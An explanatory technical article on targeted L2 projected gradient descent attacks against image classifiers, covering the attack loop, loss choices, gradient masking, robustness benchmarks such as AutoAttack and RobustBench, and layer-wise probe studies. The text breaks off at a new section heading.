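# Targeted projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers under an L2 budget: how they work and why they transfer only in part

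## What a targeted attack is, and three meanings of transfer

A targeted adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, calculated change to an image that makes the classifier assign it a class the attacker chose. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the classifier labels it "ostrich". The original is called the clean image, the changed version is the attacked image, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between them is the perturbation. An L2 budget of ε (epsilon) limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to at most ε. The usual way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps and, after each one, moves it back within ε of the clean image if it has gone too far.

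These attacks almost always succeed against an ordinary classifier whose inner workings the attacker knows. The same attacked image fools only some other classifiers, and people usually notice no change. Researchers care about this unevenness because whatever carries over is a clue to what classifiers rely on.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier's input is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet, a larger standard collection, has photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog.

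The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest design, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights learned in training, adds a constant to each result and applies a nonlinear function, most often one that sets negative values to zero. The outputs, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain.

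The last layer turns the final activations, a vector **h**, into one raw score for each class, the logit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the logit of class c as a dot product,

z_c = **w**_c · **h**,

where **w**_c is a direction that the network learned for that class. The more **h** points along that direction, the higher the score. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities,

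p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the label is the class with the highest one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits count. For an attacker aiming at a target class t, the quantity to watch is the margin z_t − z_j over each competing class j. The attack succeeds once the margin is positive against every competitor. A perturbation can get there by raising the target's logit, by lowering the others, or by doing some of each.

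To find which pixels to change and in which direction, the attacker uses the same method that is used to train the network. Training computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the pixels instead. One backward pass through the network gives a list **g**, which contains, for each of the image's 3,072 colour values, the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly. A small perturbation **δ** changes the logit by roughly **g** · **δ**, so the attacker raises the colour values whose entries in **g** are positive and lowers those whose entries are negative.

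Most entries of **g** are small, but changes too faint to see can still overturn a decision because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and shifts of 8/255 (eight brightness levels), the score rises by about 0.96, although each value moves by only about 3 per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. A deep network is not linear, so **g** is a reliable guide only close to the image at which the attacker computed it, which is why the attack takes many small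 steps.

### Goals, access and distance

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat it as weaker than a targeted attack, because an attacker who can reach every chosen class can run the attack for each one and keep the result closest to the original image. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the experimenter picks the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported three cases: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. The choice matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, an error that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called uninteresting.

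Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and parameters, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most query the system and see its answers. Plain PGD is a white-box method because the backward pass needs the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can estimate gradients from many queries, or train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attacked images also work on the real one.

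Then there is the matter of what counts as a small change. The two common measures are

‖**δ**‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)  and  ‖**δ**‖_∞ = max_i |δ_i|.

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of a perturbation, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so they permit quite different perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change by that amount, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 rules that out but would let a single value change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. The best small step under L2 is proportional to **g**, so values with larger gradients change more, whereas under L-infinity only the signs of **g** matter and every value changes by the same amount. A success rate under one norm is therefore no guide to the rate under the other, and many of the best-known experiments used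 L-infinity.

### From the first attacks to PGD

Researchers showed in 2004 that small edits could get messages past linear spam filters. NIST credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to attack neural networks with gradients. Biggio and colleagues worked with classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), were already studying targeted attacks. Given an image **x** and a chosen label l, they looked for the perturbation **r** with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier gives **x** + **r** the label l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. They did not set a fixed budget for the perturbation. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, an early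 convolutional network for ImageNet, labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich", although the photographs looked unaltered.

They also compared the attack with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Attack perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right. The attack therefore does not work by degrading the picture.

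In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which trades precision for speed by taking a single step, adding ε times the sign of each entry of the gradient. They used it untargeted, under an L-infinity budget. With a budget of 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4 per cent of images. A single step is a weak test, however, because later work found that networks trained to withstand it could remain highly vulnerable to attacks with many steps.

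In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used many steps, clipping each pixel back into its permitted range after every one. To avoid minor errors such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, they added a targeted version aimed at the class the network considered least likely for the image, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. This version made Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, misclassify most images even at fairly small L-infinity budgets. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, from the same year, is also targeted. Like Szegedy's, it searches for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget.

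Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the usual test with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. To see whether the starting point mattered, they ran the iterative attack from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The attacks ended at widely separated points, with perturbations nearly perpendicular to one another, but the classifier's error was nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, resistance to PGD is a fair proxy for resistance to all such attacks. Their experiments mainly used untargeted attacks under an L-infinity budget, with a side test under L2.

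The conjecture has held up well enough that PGD is still widely used. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, ran it in 2025 under both norms, with 50 steps and five restarts. But the finding about end points means that an image has many perturbations that work about equally well against the attacked model, and these may not work equally well against other models. The targeted L2 form of PGD combines Szegedy's aim of reaching a chosen label at a small Euclidean distance with the stepping procedure that Mądry and colleagues made standard.

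### Three things called transfer

Researchers use "transfer", or words close to it, for three different experiments.

Activation copying, also called activation patching, takes place within one model. The experimenter runs the network on the clean image and on the attacked image, then repeats one run with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, copied selected channels from the attacked run into the clean run and let the remaining layers compute new logits. Their attacks were mostly L-infinity, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and any change of label counted as a success. When clean activations are copied into the attacked run instead, the usual score is the patch effect, the share of the logit difference between the two runs that the clean activations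 restore. Transfer is full if the copied activations alone reproduce the logits of the run they came from, partial if they move the logits some of the way, and absent if the logits don't change.

Copying clean values into an attacked network can show where the attack takes effect only if the copy is partial. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) gives an example from outside vision, in a network whose units communicate by pulses. Replacing the entire output of an early stage with its clean version restored the clean decision every time. This replacement was included as a control, and its result was guaranteed because everything later in the network depends on that output alone. Replacing the output of a single branch often restored the correct decision, but not always.

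In cross-model transfer, the experimenter computes a perturbation on one network, the attacked model, and gives the perturbed image, not the activations, to another, the receiving model. The receiver may also be a person. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point to evidence that images made to fool networks can also fool people who see them only briefly. For a targeted attack, full transfer means that the receiving model outputs the target class as often as the attacked model does. Partial transfer means that it outputs the target class less often, or that it misclassifies the image as some other class. No transfer means that it makes no more errors than it does on clean images.

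Studies differ in how they count that middle case. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) count a targeted attack as successful only when the model reports the attacker's class, whereas Szegedy and colleagues (2013) counted every error. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small MNIST networks, two on one half of the training images and one on the other half, and attacked each until it misclassified every test image. The other two networks then misclassified between 5.1 and 26.2 per cent of the altered images, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 per cent under random noise of similar size. The attacks therefore transferred to some extent, but these error rates do not measure how often the other networks reported the chosen digit. Stevinson and colleagues later found that transfer rates among small synthetic models rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' internal representations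 became more similar.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe the retraining experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They made targeted attacks on a set of training images and relabelled each attacked image with its target class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on clean images with their true labels. Adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, also uses attacked images but keeps the correct labels. In the retraining experiment, full transfer means that the new classifier does as well as one trained normally, which was 95.3 per cent correct on CIFAR-10. Partial transfer means a score between that and chance, and no transfer means a score at chance, or 10 per cent with ten classes, because the classifier learned nothing true about the target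 classes from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that retraining and cross-model transfer have a common cause. In their account, ordinary images contain faint patterns that correlate with their class but that a small perturbation can reverse. If separately trained networks learn the same patterns, one perturbation will fool several of them, and a new network can learn from it too. They allowed that other kinds of attack might exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examines that possibility and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for attacked images that exploit blind spots in one set of weights and no pattern in the data. A bug could transfer fully when an experimenter copies activations within the same model, but not at all in the retraining and cross-model experiments.

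## How the attack is computed, step by step

To run a targeted L2 attack, the attacker needs the clean image **x**, a target class t, a budget ε, a step size α, and some quantity that rises as the network comes closer to reporting the target. The simplest such quantity is the target's margin over the original class. The attack is then a loop:

1. Choose a starting perturbation **δ**, either zero or a random one no longer than ε.
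2. Run the network forward on **x** + **δ** and then backward, to get the gradient **g** of the chosen quantity with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide the gradient by its own length: **u** = **g** / ‖**g**‖₂.
4. Take a step: replace **δ** with **δ** + α**u**.
5. If **δ** is now longer than ε, multiply it by ε / ‖**δ**‖₂, which brings its length back to exactly ε.
6. Clip every value of **x** + **δ** to between 0 and 1, and let **δ** be whatever difference from **x** remains.
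7. Return to the gradient computation until the steps run out, and keep the best perturbation found on the way.
8. If the classifier still does not report the target class, start again from another random perturbation.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write one pass through the loop as

**x**⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(**x**⁽ᵏ⁾ + η∇f(**x**⁽ᵏ⁾)),

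where f is the quantity to increase, η the step size and P the return to the permitted set of images. Each pass costs one forward and one backward run of the network, so 50 steps from each of five starting points cost 250 of each.

The attack divides the gradient by its length because it measures steps in the L2 norm. A small step **s** raises f by about **g** · **s**, so the best step of Euclidean length α is parallel to **g** and raises f by about α‖**g**‖₂. The L-infinity step instead moves every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises f by about α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Dividing by the length also makes α the distance the image moves, even though gradients can be far larger for one image than for another.

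A random start makes each restart follow a different path, but does little damage by itself. In 3,072 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random step typically changes the margin by only about 1.8 per cent as much as a gradient step of the same length. Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball is already nearly ε from the centre. The number of steps times α should therefore exceed 2ε, the ball's diameter, or the attack may be unable to reach the far side.

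Rescaling gives the nearest perturbation within the budget, and clipping gives the nearest image with valid pixel values. Rescaling and then clipping always gives an image that satisfies both limits, because the clean image is itself valid and so clipping can only shrink the entries of **δ**. But the result may not be the nearest such image. Suppose the budget is 0.25, the perturbation before rescaling is (0.3, 0.4), and the first pixel value in the clean image is already at its maximum of 1. Rescaling gives (0.15, 0.2) and clipping then gives (0, 0.2), which leaves a fifth of the budget unused. The nearest permitted perturbation is (0, 0.25).

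An exact projection would choose the scaling factor so that the perturbation has length ε after clipping. Finding that factor takes a small search, since it depends on which values hit their limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use an exact projection onto both constraints for their attack under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Under L2, the simpler method usually leaves the perturbation only slightly too short, because later steps restore most of the lost length. For example, if the attack keeps taking steps of 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with the first value blocked, the perturbation settles at a length of about 0.246.

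### An example with three pixel values

This example uses a classifier with three classes and an image with three pixel values, which are far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping never applies. On the clean image, the target's margin over the original class is −1, with gradient (3, 4, 0). Its margin over a third class is −0.9, with gradient (0, 5, 0). Both margins are exactly linear in this example, to keep the arithmetic easy.

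The gradient (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so the best L2 direction for beating the original class is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Moving a distance r that way gives

margin over the original class = −1 + 5r,
margin over the third class = −0.9 + 4r.

At r = 0.15 the margins are −0.25 and −0.3, and the attack fails. At r = 0.21 they are 0.05 and −0.06, so the target scores higher than the original class, but the classifier outputs the third class. At r = 0.25 they are 0.25 and 0.1, and the classifier outputs the target. The third class overtakes the original one at r = 0.1, so an untargeted attack would succeed after less than half the distance that the targeted attack needs in this direction.

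PGD with step size 0.1 and budget 0.25, starting from the clean image and using the margin over the original class, goes as follows:

| Stage | Perturbation | Length | Margin over original class | Margin over third class | Class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | original |
| After one step | (0.06, 0.08, 0) | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | original and third tied |
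| After two steps | (0.12, 0.16, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | third |
| Third step, before rescaling | (0.18, 0.24, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | target, but over budget |
| Third step, after rescaling | (0.15, 0.20, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | target |

An L-infinity step would have followed the signs of the gradient, (1, 1, 0), and changed the first two values equally. Scaled to an L2 length of 0.25, that step gives a margin of about 0.24 over the original class, compared with 0.25 for the L2 step. The difference is small here because the gradient entries 3 and 4 are close. It grows when a few entries are much larger than the rest, since the sign step changes pixels with small nonzero gradients as much as those with large ones.

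### How large the usual budgets are

If the attack spreads a perturbation of L2 length ε evenly over an image's n pixel values, each value changes by ε/√n. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Spread over 3,072 values, that works out to about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. The usual budget on ImageNet is 3, six times as large, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the change per value is slightly smaller, at about 0.0077, or 2 levels.

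These figures are root-mean-square averages, and an L2 attack concentrates its changes where the gradient is large. They are also smaller than the usual L-infinity budgets. On ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 per value allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to about 6.1, twice the L2 budget. If pixels were scaled from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same CIFAR-10 budget would be 127.5.

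An attack can succeed with changes smaller than two levels per value. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one level.

### What the attack tries to increase

In the worked example, the attack raised the target's margin over the original class, and the target also overtook the third class only because the two gradients happened to point in similar directions. If they had pointed in opposite directions, the target could have overtaken the original class without becoming the classifier's prediction. The choice of loss determines how the attack handles the other classes.

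Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, is −log p_t for the target class. Lowering it means raising log p_t, and differentiating the softmax formula gives

∇ log p_t = Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∇(z_t − z_j).

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore, up to an overall scale, an average of the gradients of all the margins, with each competitor weighted by its current probability. On the example's clean image, the original class has probability 0.44, the third class 0.40 and the target 0.16. The first step points along (0.33, 0.94, 0), which raises the target's score relative to both competitors.

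The same formula shows that all the weights approach 0 as p_t approaches 1, so a targeted cross-entropy attack stalls only after it has succeeded. An untargeted attack raises −log p_y for the correct class y, and its gradient is Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇(z_j − z_y). The weights p_j are close to 0 on any clean image that the network classifies with high confidence, so the gradient can vanish before the attack has begun. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a small gradient a usable size, but it can't help if the computer has rounded all the entries to exactly zero.

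The logit-difference loss avoids this by leaving out the softmax. Its targeted form is z_t − max_{j≠t} z_j, the target class's margin over the strongest competing class. It is positive exactly when the attack succeeds, and its gradient doesn't fade as the network's confidence grows. However, the gradient changes direction abruptly when a different class becomes the strongest competitor. In the example, the first step leaves the original and third classes tied. If the attacker then uses the third class as the competitor, the attack moves along (0, 1, 0), turns back towards the original class, and ends at about (0.105, 0.227, 0) after rescaling.

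In this example, the attack reaches the target in three steps with each of the three objectives, but the final margins differ. The smaller of the two final margins is 0.10 with the simple margin over the original class, 0.19 with cross-entropy and 0.22 with the logit difference. No perturbation of length 0.25 could raise this smaller margin above 0.226.

Croce and Hein proposed a further loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), because logit differences still depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can upset the arithmetic of an attack. In its untargeted form, the new loss is

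DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. The targeted form is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4))).

The loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits or when they are all multiplied by a positive constant. But the numerator of the targeted form compares the target only with the correct class, so it can become positive while a third class has the highest logit, as happened at r = 0.21. This is a weakness for an attacker who needs one particular label, but Croce and Hein could accept it because they used targets to find any misclassification.

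The choice of loss matters more under the L-infinity norm than under L2. In 2020 they ran their attack untargeted on 43 networks trained against L-infinity attacks and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The averages were 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 with the logit difference and 48.5 with DLR. On networks trained against L2 attacks, they called the differences marginal. In April 2026 Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, also found a small difference on a newer CIFAR-10 network. Under an L2 budget of 128/255, its robust accuracy was 84.45 per cent with cross-entropy and 83.86 with DLR.

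These losses serve only to make the attack succeed on the attacked model, and researchers have designed others to make it transfer to other models.

### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though a successful perturbation exists within the budget. PGD then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is.

Scaling up a network's logits, deliberately or by accident, can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Croce and Hein showed this in 2020 on a defended CIFAR-10 network, using an untargeted L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every decision of the network unchanged, made the attack work. In their full evaluation, the network was 81.30 per cent accurate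 on clean images and still 79.67 per cent accurate under the cross-entropy attack. Targeted attacks with the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16 per cent.

Masking can have other causes that no change of loss will fix, such as randomness in the network or operations whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. For this reason Croce and Hein combined several attacks into one test, AutoAttack. It contains

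- an untargeted attack with cross-entropy,
- attacks with targeted DLR on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes,
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary,
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries.

A network counts as robust on an image only if all the attacks fail. When Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, the reason is probably gradient masking, since an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.4 per cent to 18.5 per cent when tested this way.

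Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to avoid this problem by setting entry rules for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. A defence must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, and it must not use randomness or run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. They chose these rules because defences that break them often hamper gradient attacks without making the network much more robust.

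Masking also makes transfer results harder to interpret. Carlini and Wagner found that attacked images made on an undefended network also fooled a network whose defence had stopped earlier attacks. On such a network, an attack computed elsewhere can do better than one computed on the network itself. If PGD has a low success rate on the model it was computed on, the cause may therefore be bad gradients, a possibility worth ruling out before drawing conclusions from how far the attack transfers.

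### Adaptive steps and smallest perturbations

In plain PGD, the experimenter chooses the step size. Croce and Hein found that this choice strongly affects the result, and that with a fixed step the loss soon stops improving, so a high number of iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Their Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the permitted ball, and adds momentum by making each move 75 per cent the new step and 25 per cent a continuation of the last one.

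Auto-PGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70 and 80, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step if fewer than 75 per cent of the moves since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long first stage explores the ball, and the shorter steps refine what it found. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 L-infinity networks, and was also most often the strongest version under L2.

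The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner has no fixed budget and looks for the shortest perturbation that succeeds. In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the description of a software library for such attacks, it minimises

‖**x**′ − **x**‖₂² + c · max(max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t + κ, 0).

The first term keeps the attacked image **x**′ close to the clean one. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the target class's score exceeds every other class's by at least κ, a margin that the attacker sets. The attacker searches for the smallest constant c that works, because a smaller one leaves the image too close to the original for the attack to succeed, and a larger one makes the perturbation longer than necessary. The method writes each pixel value as (tanh w + 1)/2 and optimises w. This expression lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the pixel values don't need clipping.

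In the three-value example with κ = 0, the shortest successful perturbation is about (0.093, 0.18, 0). Its length is 0.203, compared with 0.225 for the straight path along (0.6, 0.8, 0). There, the target is exactly tied with both competitors. Requiring a lead of κ = 0.1 raises the length to 0.224. With a low κ, this method produces an attacked image right at the decision boundary, whereas PGD normally uses its whole budget and can end well beyond it. Two experiments on "successful attacks" can therefore involve rather different images, and a perturbation just large enough to change the classification is also the easiest to undo.

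Smallest-perturbation attacks record the shortest successful perturbation they find for each image, which gives the success rate at every budget at once, whereas a run of PGD gives it at only one. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after every success and expands it otherwise. They tested the combination on 13 defended networks that they had not used to design it. Under L2, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them at the smallest of three computing budgets. The comparison covers the whole range of ε, which puts AutoAttack at some disadvantage because it was built for one ε at a time. Here too, any misclassification counted as a success, even in the runs that aimed at particular classes to guide the search.

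### Which class to aim for

An attacker who needs one particular label has a fixed target, but in many experiments the researcher picks the target, and robustness tests may try several. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. These are sensible guesses, but a high logit doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation can reach the class.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, start from the linear case, where the answer is exact. To make class j overtake the original class o, the attacker must close the gap z_o − z_j, and each unit of distance closes it by at most the length of the gradient of that difference. The shortest L2 perturbation that does it therefore has length

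(z_o − z_j) / ‖∇z_o − ∇z_j‖₂.

Suppose that one class is 1 logit behind with a gradient length of 2, and another is 2 logits behind with a gradient length of 10. The second class is closer, at 2/10 = 0.2 compared with 1/2 = 0.5, even though its logit is further behind. In the worked example, the target is 1/5 = 0.2 away and the third class is 0.1/√10, or about 0.03, away, so a researcher who wanted any error would aim for the third class.

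For a fixed target, the formula gives a lower limit on the length needed, because the target must have a higher logit than every other class, not just the original one. That is why the example needs a length of 0.203 instead of 0.2. Deep networks are only roughly linear over such distances, but Melamed and colleagues found that logits predicted from the gradient at the clean image were close to the real ones along the path of an attack.

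Their method, MALT, computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine that score best. They tested it in 2024 on defended CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, only under L-infinity budgets, and counted any wrong label as a success. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus a few more, but its main gain is speed, as it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. In two of their ImageNet examples, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never tried them. Such cases are rare, and the extra successes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points. On RobustBench, MALT lowered the top CIFAR-100 entry's robust accuracy from 42.67 to 42.66 per cent.

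Targeting several classes in turn works better than repeating an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein compared DLR attacks on nine target classes with five restarts of the untargeted version, and the targeted attacks were stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On an ImageNet network under an L2 budget of 3, the targeted attacks reduced robust accuracy to 28.3 per cent, compared with 30.9 per cent for the untargeted ones. A plausible reason is that untargeted restarts tend to move toward the same nearby class, while separate targets direct the search toward different classes.

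The 2026 variant of Auto-PGD by Al-Najjar and Jelasity gets most of this benefit from a single untargeted attack. It starts with a cross-entropy gradient, then switches to DLR. In its stronger form, the first few DLR steps also push the image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth, until that class stops changing between steps. On the CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 128/255, this reduced robust accuracy to 83.65 per cent in 288 seconds. The targeted attacks reached 83.63 per cent in 2,339 seconds, about eight times as long. With five restarts on another L2-trained network, the variant took closer to half as long as the targeted attacks. It is an efficient way to measure robustness, but it can't replace a targeted attack for someone who needs a particular label.

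### Current results under L2

In the CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues publish for L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, a normally trained network classifies 94.78 per cent of clean images correctly and 0.00 per cent under attack. The best entry, a large convolutional network (WideResNet-70-16) from a 2023 paper, is 95.54 per cent accurate on clean images and 84.97 per cent under attack. Its adversarial training included extra images generated by diffusion models. The runner-up, from 2024, is 84.33 per cent accurate under attack. In 2020, the best of the five L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested reached 72.91 per cent.

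*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 20 robust models in this table, the latest from 2024. Their average accuracy is 91.79 per cent on clean images and 76.36 per cent under attack. The L-infinity table for the same images has 98 models. Progress at the top of the L2 table seems to have paused, though this may be as much because researchers prefer L-infinity as because the problem is difficult.

The leading figure has held up fairly well against newer attacks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 84.85 per cent for what appears to be the same network, using a budget of 128/255, which is slightly more than 0.5.

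Croce and colleagues list an L-infinity table for ImageNet but no L2 table, so no comparable ranking exists. The 28.3 per cent figure from 2020 is for a single network, whose developers had reported 35.09 per cent. Scionis and colleagues used the same L2 budget of 3 on ten defended ImageNet networks in 2026, but all ten had been trained against L-infinity attacks.

RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy against untargeted attacks, so its percentages don't measure how often an attack reaches a chosen class, though they roughly limit that rate. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, known attacks cause errors on about 10.6 per cent of all test images that were classified correctly before the attack, and an attacker who needs one particular wrong label can't succeed more often than one who accepts any. The ranking also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under L2,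 17 of 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places.

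## How the disturbance grows from layer to layer

Success rates measure only a network's output. An attack that changes each pixel value by a couple of brightness levels changes the logits enough to reverse a decision, so the layers in between must enlarge the disturbance. To find out where, researchers run the clean and attacked images through the same network and compare the activations at each layer. Their results seem to conflict, since some studies locate this growth in the last few layers and others in the first few.

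### What a probe reads at each layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed. If a probe on layer 20 can distinguish cats from trucks, then that layer contains the information that separates them in a form that a weighted sum can extract. On clean images, probes are generally more accurate at deeper layers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this method and the objection that an overly simple probe underestimates what a layer contains.

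In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took a ResNet152, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and put a probe on every layer. They wanted to know whether, when an attack makes the network label a car "tortoise", its layers represent tortoise features, such as the pattern on the shell, or still represent the car's wheels and doors. They made 128 targeted attacks on the full classifier under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and ran the probes on the attacked images. In all but the last layers, the probes identified the original class almost as accurately as on clean images. The average probability of the target class rose only in the last layers.

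They then ran 512 attacks against the probes at each of several layers. Probe accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero every time, but attacks on early layers mostly harmed early probes, and the same held for middle and late layers. This seems odd because later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on. A likely explanation is that the probe and the next layer use different directions in the same activations, so an attack can disrupt one with little effect on the other.

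*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a workshop paper on these experiments, concludes more broadly that the internal representations of deep networks are more robust by default than researchers had assumed. The probe results alone don't establish this. Early probes are less accurate even on clean images, so a genuine picture of the target class might not score high on them either. A probe trained on clean activations also always outputs one of the ten classes, even when an attacked image produces activations unlike those of any class.

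Earlier work had suggested the same thing. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) attacked ImageNet networks with L-infinity PGD, targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. They then used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations at a chosen layer match a given set. Inverting the activations of the attacked images produced pictures very similar to those produced by inverting the activations of the clean images, even at deep layers.

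Even so, a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255 moved the activations just before the logits of a ResNet-152 by an average cosine distance of 0.60, or an angle of about 66 degrees. So a layer can retain a recognisable picture of the dog while its activations point in a very different direction from the clean ones.

Ganeshan and colleagues also designed an attack to disrupt every layer. It lowers the activations that are above average at each position and raises the rest. With the same budget, images reconstructed from the activations lost the clean image's content, and the cosine distance before the logits rose to 0.81. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to severely disrupt a network's middle layers. Ordinary attacks leave the content in those layers recognizable because their loss depends only on the final scores, and further disruption there would not improve it.

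Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, offer a theoretical argument for the same pattern. They attach extra classifiers to the intermediate layers and consider the set of all images for which the first few classifiers give a particular sequence of predictions. Each further classifier can only shrink this set, so an attacked image that changes the final classifier's prediction may still belong to the larger set defined by the earlier ones. This shows that intermediate layers can keep the original class, but not how often they do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes measure how often this happens, at least for one network and one kind of attack.

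### How far the activations move

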